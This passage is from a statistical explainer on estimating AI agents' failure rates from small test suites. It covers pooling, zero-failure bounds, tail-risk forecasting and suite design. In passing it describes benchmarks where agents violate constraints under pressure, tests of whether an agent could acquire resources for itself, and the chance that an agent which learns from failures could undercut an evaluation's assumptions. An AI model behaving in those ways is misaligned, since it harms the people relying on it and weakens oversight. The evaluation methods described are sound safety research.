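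Medical priors are also too narrow for most agent tests. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, reproduce a classification in which a τ of 0.1 to 0.5 is "reasonable" and anything above 1 is "fairly extreme". It applies to odds ratios, which compare a treatment group with a control group in the same trial, so much of what makes one trial's patients sicker than another's cancels out. Nothing similar cancels out in one agent's failure rates. For GPT-5 on medium-difficulty GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues measured an average of 54% and an intraclass correlation of 0.75, which correspond to a τ of about 6.

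A half-normal prior with a scale of 2 or more therefore seems a better starting point for agents, with at least one narrower and one wider prior as a check. Röver and colleagues note that overestimating τ is often the less harmful error, since it widens the prediction interval. But very heavy-tailed priors can make the interval too wide. They compare a half-normal prior with a half-Cauchy prior, which has a much longer tail, with both scaled to a median τ of 1. Before any data, the half-normal prior puts 95% of new log-odds within 3.2 of the centre. Under the half-Cauchy prior, the same 95% extends to 10.1 from the centre, where the odds of failure could be over 20,000 times the odds on the middle task.

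Statisticians disagree about another popular choice, the inverse-gamma prior on τ². *Bayesian Methods for Meta-Analyses of Binary Outcomes* says it may make fitting more stable when events are rare, but that its settings can substantially change the results. Röver and colleagues discourage it. It appeals mainly because it is mathematically convenient in a simpler problem, where the analyst observes the varying quantities directly and any difference between them proves that the variance is above zero. Failure counts can differ between tasks by chance alone, so the prior should allow τ to be zero.

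Medical researchers can also base priors on past reviews. *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses* uses a large archive of them to predict how much the studies in a new review will differ. This is useful because just under 75% of the 22,453 meta-analyses the paper cites had five studies or fewer. An organisation that has tested many agents could do the same with its own earlier suites if it kept the results for each task.

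### Partial pooling and the task that failed nine times

A hierarchical model also changes the estimates for the tasks that evaluators did test. The observed rate on the worst task in the invented suite is 90%, but part of that is probably bad luck, since evaluators are more likely to see nine failures if chance went against the agent. In the beta-binomial model, the estimate for a task is:

(failures + α) / (runs + α + β)

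This is 9.33/11.65, or 80%, for the worst task and 0.33/11.65, or about 3%, for a task with no failures. Statisticians call this method *partial pooling* because each estimate moves part of the way towards the common average of 20%. With ten runs, the task's own results have 86% of the weight and the average has the other 14%. If the evaluators had run the worst task only twice and seen two failures, the estimate would be 64%.

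An evaluator deciding whether to let the agent do that task would hardly care whether its failure rate is 80% or 90%. Partial pooling matters more when a suite has hundreds of tasks with a few runs each, because many of the highest observed rates will then be high partly by chance. Partial pooling also assumes that the tasks are exchangeable. If the task with nine failures is one of the two in which the agent publishes something, there is no good reason to pull its estimate towards those of ten tasks in which the agent doesn't.

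A new task has no results yet, so its predicted failure rate depends entirely on the common distribution. Once the evaluator runs it, the same formula applies. In the invented example, one run without a failure would lower the task's expected failure rate from 20% to 12%.

### Adding task families

When tasks come in families, the model needs another level:

log-odds of failure = μ + family effect + task effect

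Family effects and task effects come from separate normal distributions centred on zero, and the evaluator estimates the standard deviation of each. For a new task, the evaluator draws a new task effect, and also a new family effect if the suite doesn't cover the task's family. If the suite does cover it, the data already provide some information about the family effect.

Suppose μ is −2, the standard deviation is 1.5 between families and 1 between tasks within a family, and the evaluator knows these values exactly.

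| Where the new task comes from | Median failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A family that is safer than average by one standard deviation | 3% | 0.4% to 18% |
| A family that is riskier than average by one standard deviation | 38% | 8% to 81% |
| A family the suite does not cover | 12% | 0.4% to 82% |

For the safe family, the extra level gives a much more useful answer than a single range for all tasks, but only if the operator can tell in advance that the new task belongs to that family. The evaluator also needs a reasonable number of families. With only two, as when grouping the Singapore–Korea scenarios by institute, the estimated standard deviation between families would depend mostly on the prior.

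*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fits a model like this to results from nine agent benchmarks, with tasks nested in benchmarks. Each AI model has a general ability and a separate effect for each benchmark. The paper uses both to estimate an AI model's ability on a benchmark in the data, but assumes that only the general ability carries over to a new benchmark. Evaluators should likewise use a task family's effect to estimate the failure rate on tasks in that family, but not on tasks in a new one.

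Some suites have no labelled families. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) group prompts automatically by similarity of wording and let the data determine the number of groups, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They tested this on four sets of attack prompts with two small language models, sampling each model 25 times. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, and the grouped model cut the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

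Their model isn't suitable for predicting the failure rate of a new family, though. It gives each group its own failure rate with a separate uniform prior, so the groups share no common distribution. For a new group, it would always treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The interval it reports is for the average of the groups in the benchmark, which is why it can sometimes be narrower than the naive one. On one set of attacks, the naive interval for the success rate was 22% to 40% and the grouped model's was 24% to 28%.

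### Using task features to predict failure

Families are one kind of advance information about a task. Evaluators can also use measurable features, such as the number of services involved or whether the agent can publish anything. Meta-analysts call this *meta-regression*. The model becomes:

log-odds of failure = μ + b × feature + τz

Here b measures how much the feature changes the log-odds, and τ now measures only the differences between tasks that the feature doesn't explain. In the invented data, suppose again that the tasks with five and nine failures are the only two that involve publishing. The between-task standard deviation is 25 percentage points for all 12 tasks, but only about 5 points for the other ten. A new task without publishing therefore probably has a failure rate not far from 10%.

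This result would be convincing only if the evaluator had chosen the feature before seeing the counts. With 12 tasks and dozens of possible features, an evaluator can nearly always find a feature that the worst tasks share. The evaluator would also have only two earlier results to use in estimating the failure rate on a new publishing task.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested how well task features predict an agent's success on coding tasks it hasn't attempted. They started from a model used in educational testing, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They first estimated each task's difficulty from many agents' results, then trained a regression to predict difficulty from the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution. One version also had a language model rate each task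 on 15 criteria.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline uses only past average success rates, and the upper bound comes from a model that has already seen the results it is predicting.

| What is new | Benchmark | Baseline | Best predictor from task features | Upper bound |
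|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a known benchmark | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks in a known benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Tasks in a known benchmark | GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| A whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| A whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Features help, but predictions are noticeably worse for a new benchmark, as they are for a new task family. An operator's predictions would probably be even worse, because a real job rarely comes with a reference solution and tests. In a related comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a predictor that used the language model's ratings scored 0.85 with all the material and 0.79 with only the problem statement.

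AUC also measures only ranking. If every predicted failure rate were half the true rate, the AUC would be the same as if the predictions were exact. A predictor that ranks tasks well can help an evaluator choose which untested tasks to try first, but the evaluator would have to compare its predicted rates with observed ones before using it to estimate a failure rate. Ge and colleagues also studied success at coding, and the features that make a task hard may not be the ones that make an agent behave unsafely.

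### Comparisons of the models on agent data

Luettgau and colleagues compared the binomial and beta-binomial models on the 165 GAIA tasks. They ran four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, ten times per task, for a total of 11,650 results. On most tasks the models succeeded either every time or never. The beta-binomial model fit these results better than an otherwise identical binomial one, and the researchers recommend it for agent evaluations.

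The binomial model included a difficulty for each task, but that difficulty was the same for every language model. The beta-binomial version also lets a language model do unexpectedly well or badly on a particular task. The comparison therefore shows that language models have individual weak spots, but it doesn't settle which distribution is better for a single agent's failure rates. The fit measure also estimates how well each statistical model would predict more results on the same tasks, which is easier than predicting results on a new task.

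Two other studies found the same kind of extra variation. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) added it to an ability-minus-difficulty model of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool-using agents. The fit improved markedly on both. The ranking of agents barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. This problem therefore matters for estimating a failure rate, though probably not for choosing the best agent. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, the beta-binomial model beat the binomial one by 155 units of predictive score, with a standard error of 21.

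*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares four methods: naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, a cluster bootstrap and a hierarchical Bayesian model. The first two ignored the structure of the data and gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. The Bayesian model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

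That stability is an advantage for small suites, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. A prior pulls estimates towards the same values whatever the sample, so a strong enough prior would make them perfectly stable and possibly wrong. The scale of 0.1 in the earlier table is an example.

### When a simpler method is good enough

Hierarchical models take more work, and more can go wrong. Luettgau and colleagues themselves rate the effort of checking a fitted model as high. Lin and Xu warn that the fitting software may not reach a reliable answer with fewer than about ten studies or events. In the simulations of *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, which compared event rates between two groups, a binomial model did better than continuity corrections when there were many studies, but the corrections sometimes did better when there were few.

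If the decision depends only on the average failure rate, the cluster bootstrap is usually enough. It can also handle more levels of grouping. For agents that operate a computer, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling scenarios first, then environment settings, then runs. A count model can also estimate an average well, given enough tasks. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* cites simulations with 30 groups and an event rate of 1%, in which 95% confidence intervals from a model with normally distributed log-odds contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time.

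The bootstrap is much less useful for a single new task, because it can only return failure rates that the suite has already produced. A fitted distribution also covers the rates between and beyond those, but its accuracy there depends on whether its assumed shape is right. The bell curve is the standard assumption in medical meta-analyses, but *The normality assumption on between-study random effects was questionable* tested thousands of them, each with at least ten studies, and found significant departures from a bell curve in 15% to 26%, depending on the type of outcome.

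For a suite of a dozen tasks, the beta-binomial fit by moments is a reasonable first calculation because it takes a few lines of arithmetic and needs no correction for zero counts. A full Bayesian fit is worth the extra work when the decision depends on the chance that a new task is very risky, or when the suite has task families or unequal numbers of runs. Exchangeability alone provides a rough check on either model. If the 12 invented tasks and a new one are exchangeable, the chance that the agent fails all ten runs of the new task, a worse result than on any task in the suite, is at most 1 in 13, or about 8%. The beta-binomial estimate of 1.5% is within that bound.

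## Estimating risk when few or no failures were seen

The methods described so far need at least a few failures. If an agent passes every run, the observed failure rates are all 0%, and so are the usual estimates of their average and spread. Evaluators can still calculate how high the true failure rate could be before seeing no failures becomes implausible.

### The upper bound after no failures

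If an agent fails each run independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a failure rate above the 95% upper bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

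The formula assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. An agent's runs on one task have the same problem.

### Counting tasks instead of runs

Model B's 60 clean runs on the six Singaporean scenarios give a bound of 4.9% if n is 60. But for new scenarios, n should be six, because each scenario provides one independent observation, "no failure in ten runs". The bound is then 39%, meaning that up to 39% of new scenarios could show at least one failure under the same testing.

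The average failure rate could also be as high as 39%. For any given average, the lumpy agent, which always fails some tasks and never fails the rest, is the most likely to get through the suite without a failure. If it always failed 39% of tasks, six randomly drawn tasks would have a 5% chance of including none of them. For agents whose failures are less concentrated in particular tasks, the bound depends on the intraclass correlation.

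| Intraclass correlation | Upper bound on the average failure rate after six clean tasks with ten runs each |
|---|---|
| 0 (even agent) | 4.9% |
| 0.38 (invented data set) | 13% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 1 (lumpy agent) | 39% |

The two middle rows assume that task failure rates follow a beta distribution. Results from a suite with no failures can't show which row applies, so an evaluator has to use a correlation estimated on another suite or use the bottom row. Even the bottom row assumes that the new tasks are exchangeable with the tested ones. Model B failed 40% of its runs on the Korean scenarios in the same pipeline, slightly above the widest bound.

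AI developers' published zeros are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs on one task. Anthropic's counted separate challenges, each with 30 attempts, and the Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge. A reader can't put these counts into the same formula as if they were all independent trials. A "0%" with no denominator is even harder to interpret, because it could be a small rate rounded down.

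### No violations in 40 scenarios

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs on ODCV-Bench, which tests how agents behave under pressure to hit a target. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, and the model ran each one twice. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* gives bootstrap intervals for all 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7's interval is 0.0% to 0.0%, because resampling scenarios with no violations can only give a rate of zero.

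The researchers therefore added an exact bound that counts scenarios:

1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%

They used 0.025 instead of 0.05 because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. A one-sided bound would be 7.2%. Counting all 80 runs as independent would have roughly halved the two-sided bound, to 4.5%, but the two runs on a scenario share nearly all their content. The 8.8% is a bound on the chance that a new scenario of the same kind produces a violation in either of its two versions, so it isn't directly comparable with the other models' intervals, which are for the share of runs with a violation.

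The 8.8% figure is also unreliable as a ceiling for ordinary use. The researchers call the benchmark "a targeted stress test, not ... an estimate of deployment-wide failure rates". The models also ran with minimal randomness, so a scenario with a small chance of a violation would probably have shown none.

Seeing zero failures is also not much different from seeing one. The previous version of the model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a violation in one run in 80, or 1.3%. The paired interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.9 percentage points to no change, and the researchers treat the difference as noise.

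### How much a clean record changes the odds

An upper bound shows which failure rates are implausible, but a decision often depends on whether the agent is acceptably safe. Kaur measures how far a record with no failures should shift belief between the hypotheses that the agent is acceptably safe and that it is not, using the ratio of the record's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable and a rate of 0.05% is acceptable. On 520 independent prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests, a model with the unacceptable rate has a 59% chance of showing no failures, and a model with the acceptable rate has a 77% chance. Seeing no failures therefore multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still think there was a 44% chance that it was unacceptable. If both rates were ten times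 higher, the same result would divide those odds by about 14.

An evaluation with no failures is good evidence that failures aren't common, but it does little to rule out rare ones. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. Running that many prompts is feasible, but agent suites often have only a few dozen tasks.

Making the test more revealing can help more than making it longer. In red-teaming, testers actively try to cause a failure. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one attempt with this procedure doesn't succeed, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a failure rate of 0.1%. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models would provide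 no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real procedure would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

### Why the prior decides the answer

Test results with no failures contain almost no information about tau, the spread in failure rates between tasks. Consider one agent that fails 0.1% of the time on every task, and another that always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest. Each has a 94% chance of passing all ten runs on each of six tasks. But if a firm chooses one new task, the first agent will rarely fail on it, while the second has a 1% chance of failing every time.

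A hierarchical model doesn't remove this problem. The calculation gives no answer with the flat prior on the centre μ used earlier for the invented data. A lower μ always fits a record with no failures better, so the posterior spreads out towards minus infinity. An evaluator has to choose an informative prior for how low the failure rate is likely to be, and another for how much tasks differ.

The next table shows the expected failure rate on a new task after an agent completes ten runs on each of six tasks without a failure. The rows are two priors for the average failure rate. One treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and the other is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. The columns are two extreme beliefs about how much failure rates vary between tasks.

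| Prior for the average failure rate | All tasks have the same rate | Each task always fails or never fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Estimates from the same 60 runs differ by a factor of 20. In the bottom right cell, the evaluator started with an expected rate of 1% and ended with 0.9%, so the estimate came almost entirely from the prior.

In principle, the clean record provides some evidence about how much the failure rate varies between tasks. Under the uniform prior, a clean record is about nine times as probable if the agent always passes or always fails each task as it is if every task has the same failure rate. This is because the uniform prior gives most of its weight to high failure rates, and an agent with the same high failure rate on every task would almost never pass all 60 runs. If the evaluator expects very low failure rates,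 a clean record is likely in both cases, so it provides almost no evidence about the variation.

### Reporting a range over priors

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues respond to this problem by reporting a range of answers. In their method, HIP-LLM, evaluators give each parameter of the prior an interval instead of a single value, and the software finds the lowest and highest results over all combinations. This technique is known as *imprecise probability*.

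Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. Under a Beta(2, 2) prior, the estimated chance of heads is 36%. If both parameters can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 29% to 43%. (The paper prints a narrower range, 31% to 38%, which leaves out the most unequal combinations.)

With no heads in ten flips, the same priors give 7% to 21%. The upper end is now three times the lower one, compared with one and a half times before, and it would still be three times as high after a thousand flips without a head. More flips without a head lower both ends of the range but never remove the relative difference between them.

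Evaluators should also check what the extreme combinations of prior parameters imply before using the intervals. In another of the paper's examples, an assessor believes that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks. The researchers translate this into a beta prior with a first parameter between 8 and 18 and a second between 2 and 4. But parameters of 8 and 4 give a mean of 67%, which is outside the assessor's range. The method assumes that the system's memory is cleared between tasks, and the researchers exclude agentic workflows in which one task affects the next.

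Safety engineers use a related method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, for software that has never failed. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applied it to catastrophic robot failures, because operators normally redesign a robot after a catastrophe, making the old failure data obsolete. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

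For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that at most 1% of scenarios would show a failure in ten runs, and assumes nothing else about that percentage. After six clean scenarios, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief gives a 1.6% chance that the next scenario shows a failure. If the assessor were only 50% sure, the chance would be 5.2%. These estimates are much more useful than the 39% bound, but the improvement comes from the assessor's belief, which needs good evidence from outside the suite.

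### From task risk to deployment risk

A deployment usually involves many runs, and the chance of at least one failure depends on how those runs are spread over tasks. Under the beta-binomial fit to the invented data (α = 0.33, β = 1.32), a run on a new task has a 20% chance of failing. If ten runs are each on a different new task, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

If all ten runs are on one new task, they share an unknown failure rate. The chance that all n runs are clean is then a product:

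β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a run is clean if all the earlier ones were. It rises from 80% for the first run to 88% for the second and 97% for the tenth, because each clean run makes it more likely that the task is one of the safe ones. The product of the ten factors is 46%, so the chance of at least one failure is 54%.

| Number of runs | Chance of any failure, each run on a different new task | Chance of any failure, all runs on one new task |
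|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 54% |
| 100 | almost certain | 78% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | 90% |

The expected number of failures in ten runs is two in either case. When the runs are all on one task, the failures are concentrated in fewer deployments, and a deployment with at least one failure has 3.7 on average instead of 2.2.

After ten clean runs on the new task, its expected failure rate falls from 20% to 2.8%. Under the fitted model, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs is then 53%. Treating 2.8% as the task's known failure rate would instead give 94% (1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94). The model's figure is lower because 2.8% is an average over many tasks with rates close to zero, which could run for a very long time without a failure, and a few with much higher rates. These figures again treat the fitted α and β as exact.

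The arithmetic also changes if the agent can build on earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous project, such as acquiring resources for itself. Because complete successes are rare, evaluators split the project into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and see whether it gets past. In these tests, a clean record means the agent never did.

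Suppose an agent attempts each of four milestones ten times without passing any, and its chance of completing the whole project in deployment must stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If all four milestones are equally hard, the 40 failed attempts put an upper bound of 8.8% on the chance of passing each one, so the chance of passing four in a row is at most about 0.006%. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, the deployment can include up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the maximum falls to 10 attempts.

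An agent that saves files or notes between sessions may be closer to the second case, so evaluators need to know what a failed attempt erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared starting points. Their test doesn't check this assumption, which an agent that learned from its failures could violate.

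### Extrapolating to the worst tasks

A large deployment will include tasks too rare to appear in any suite. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast how bad the worst of these will be. For single queries to a language model, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is equivalent to a task failure rate. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities for particular words can measure a small elicitation probability, such as one in a million, even for a query that has never produced a bad answer.

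The method has four steps:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which stretches out the differences between small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, and estimate what fraction of all queries would exceed each one.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts a roughly straight line for many distributions.
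4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

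Evaluators can use the same line to forecast the share of queries above a chosen risk level, or the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce a bad answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

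Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way to give the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched each one for a keyword. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

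The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. The largest deployments tested were about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two more specific requirements: the line must stay straight far beyond the data, and the evaluation set must include the kinds of input that will turn out worst. If one in 300 deployment inputs is of an especially dangerous kind, an evaluation set of 44 will probably contain none of that kind, and the fitted line will describe only ordinary inputs.

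They tested the method on real user prompts that the source data set marks as toxic, and measured risk as the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all 11 models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. The test was harsh because the evaluation sets were smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast the maximum among 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five measures, including a similar one based on offensive words. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

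In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) improve the first step by estimating the chance of any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can measure probabilities of about one in 10,000. Such small probabilities matter when requests are repeated many times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

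Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the highest risk among unseen queries. However, they randomly split a dataset containing 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so almost every unseen query had a paraphrase in the evaluation set. This is a meaningful test of predicting risk for new wordings, since paraphrasing alone could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, but it doesn't test predictions for new requests.

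Other methods estimate the probability of a rare behaviour directly instead of extrapolating to it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the two approaches as complementary, since direct estimates could supply the inputs to a forecast. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works even when a model is available only through its provider's interface. The paper makes no claim about the method's accuracy for behaviours too rare to check by ordinary sampling, where an evaluator would need it most.

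None of this transfers easily to a typical agent suite. With 12 tasks, the ten highest scores would be nearly the whole suite, not its tail. Ten runs per task are also too few to rank the tasks that showed no failures, because a task with a failure rate of 1% and one with a rate of one in a million will usually both show zero. An evaluator would need hundreds of tasks and a graded measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the probability the agent gives a forbidden action when it chooses what to do.

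## Choosing the number of tasks and of runs per task

Forecasting the worst tasks in a large deployment takes hundreds of test tasks, but most decisions need fewer. The number depends on whether the evaluator wants the average failure rate, a range for one new task's failure rate, or a bound that doesn't assume any particular distribution of failure rates. The best design for one of these can be useless for another. Running every task once gives the most precise average for a given number of runs, but it doesn't show how much the failure rate varies between tasks.

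### Tasks and runs for the average

As before, the average failure rate over k tasks with n runs each has variance B/k + W/(kn). In the invented data set, the between-task variance B is 0.0604 and the within-task variance W is 0.0996. If an evaluator does 120 runs in total, the second term is the same however the runs are divided among tasks, because kn is always 120. The first term shrinks with every added task.

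| Design | B/k | W/(kn) | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.0050 | 0.0008 | 7.7 points |
| 40 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 4.8 points |
| 120 tasks, 1 run each | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 3.7 points |

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the general result for a test in which an agent fixes a bug in a code repository after a program has rewritten the code without changing what it does. The researchers drew 20 rewritten versions for each bug and ran the agent once on each. For a fixed total of R runs, with n runs per version, the variance of the average is (nB + W)/R, where B is the variance between versions and W is the variance between runs on the same version. This variance rises with n. The average is already unbiased with one run per version, so repeats don't reduce bias either.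 The proof ignores the work of making a new version, which is reasonable when a program writes them.

To plan a suite, the evaluator can solve the variance formula for k:

k = (B + W/n) / (target standard error)²

To estimate the average to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs a standard error of about 2.55 points. With the variances in the invented data, that takes 246 tasks with one run each, 144 tasks with three runs each, or 108 tasks with ten runs each. Even with unlimited runs per task, the evaluator would need at least 93 tasks.

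These figures are only as accurate as the estimates of B and W, which usually come from a small pilot. Leaving out the task that failed nine times reduces the calculated number of tasks, at three runs each, from 144 to about 75. A cautious evaluator would plan for the larger number, or acquire tasks in batches and recalculate after each batch.

Running each task once takes the fewest total runs to estimate the average failure rate to a given precision, but it can't measure how much the failure rate varies between tasks. With one run on each of 120 random tasks, an agent that fails every task 20% of the time would produce results indistinguishable from those of an agent that always fails a fifth of tasks and never fails the rest. The evaluator therefore couldn't calculate a prediction interval for the failure rate on a new task.

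The best way to measure B itself with 120 runs is to do about three runs on each of 40 tasks, according to a textbook approximation for normally distributed results. This design estimates the average less precisely, with a standard error of 4.8 points instead of 3.7. In that case, the evaluator should fit a model to the failure counts, because adding half a failure to a task with only three runs would badly distort its rate.

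### When a new task costs more than another run

New tasks are rarely free. Somebody has to write the scenario, build its environment and check that the scoring rule works. If each task costs c_task and each run costs c_run, a suite costs k(c_task + n × c_run). For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is then proportional to

(B + W/n) × (c_task + n × c_run)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on n. One is n × B × c_run, which grows with more runs per task, and the other is W × c_task / n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

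best n = √[(c_task / c_run) × (W / B)]

If a task costs as much as 20 runs, the best n for the invented data is √(20 × 1.65), or about 6. The next table shows the results for values of n near 6, with a budget worth 3,600 runs.

| Runs per task | Tasks the budget covers | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 156 | 2.4 points |
| 6 | 138 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 120 | 2.4 points |
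| 30 | 72 | 3.0 points |

Anything from three to ten runs is about equally good, so a rough guess at the costs will do.

The cost ratio can vary greatly between agents, though. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. The median cost of one attempt at one of its 50 software-repair tasks was $3.26, but costs ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. If writing such a task cost $65 and the variances were those of the invented data, the best number of runs per task would be about 6 at the median price, 37 for the cheapest agent and 2 for the most expensive.

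Teams can also use the same tasks for several agents, but each agent needs its own runs. If five agents will be tested on the same suite, the cost of writing each task is split across five evaluations, and the best number of runs per task, n, falls from about 6 to between 2 and 3.

The number of runs can vary by task. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 models that control robots, has 42 tasks. It runs the 23 tasks with the most variable scores four times each and the other 19 once, for 111 episodes in total. The overall score varied less than it would have with three runs of every task, which takes 126 episodes. The study averages each task's runs first, so the repeated tasks get no extra weight.

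This saves runs when comparing versions of an agent on the same tasks, as the researchers do. It reduces only the uncertainty from randomness between runs, and they needed eight earlier rounds to see which tasks varied most. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new tasks would usually do better to use the extra runs on tasks not yet in the suite.

### Tasks for a range on one new task

Adding tasks narrows the prediction interval for a new task, but only down to a limit of ±1.96τ around the centre on the log-odds scale. The table assumes ten runs per task and uses the centre and τ estimated earlier from the invented data, with halves added to the counts.

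| Number of tasks | Multiplier t(k − 2) | 95% prediction interval for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.7% to 91% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2% to 76% |
| 20 | 2.10 | 3% to 70% |
| 40 | 2.02 | 4% to 67% |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 4% to 65% |

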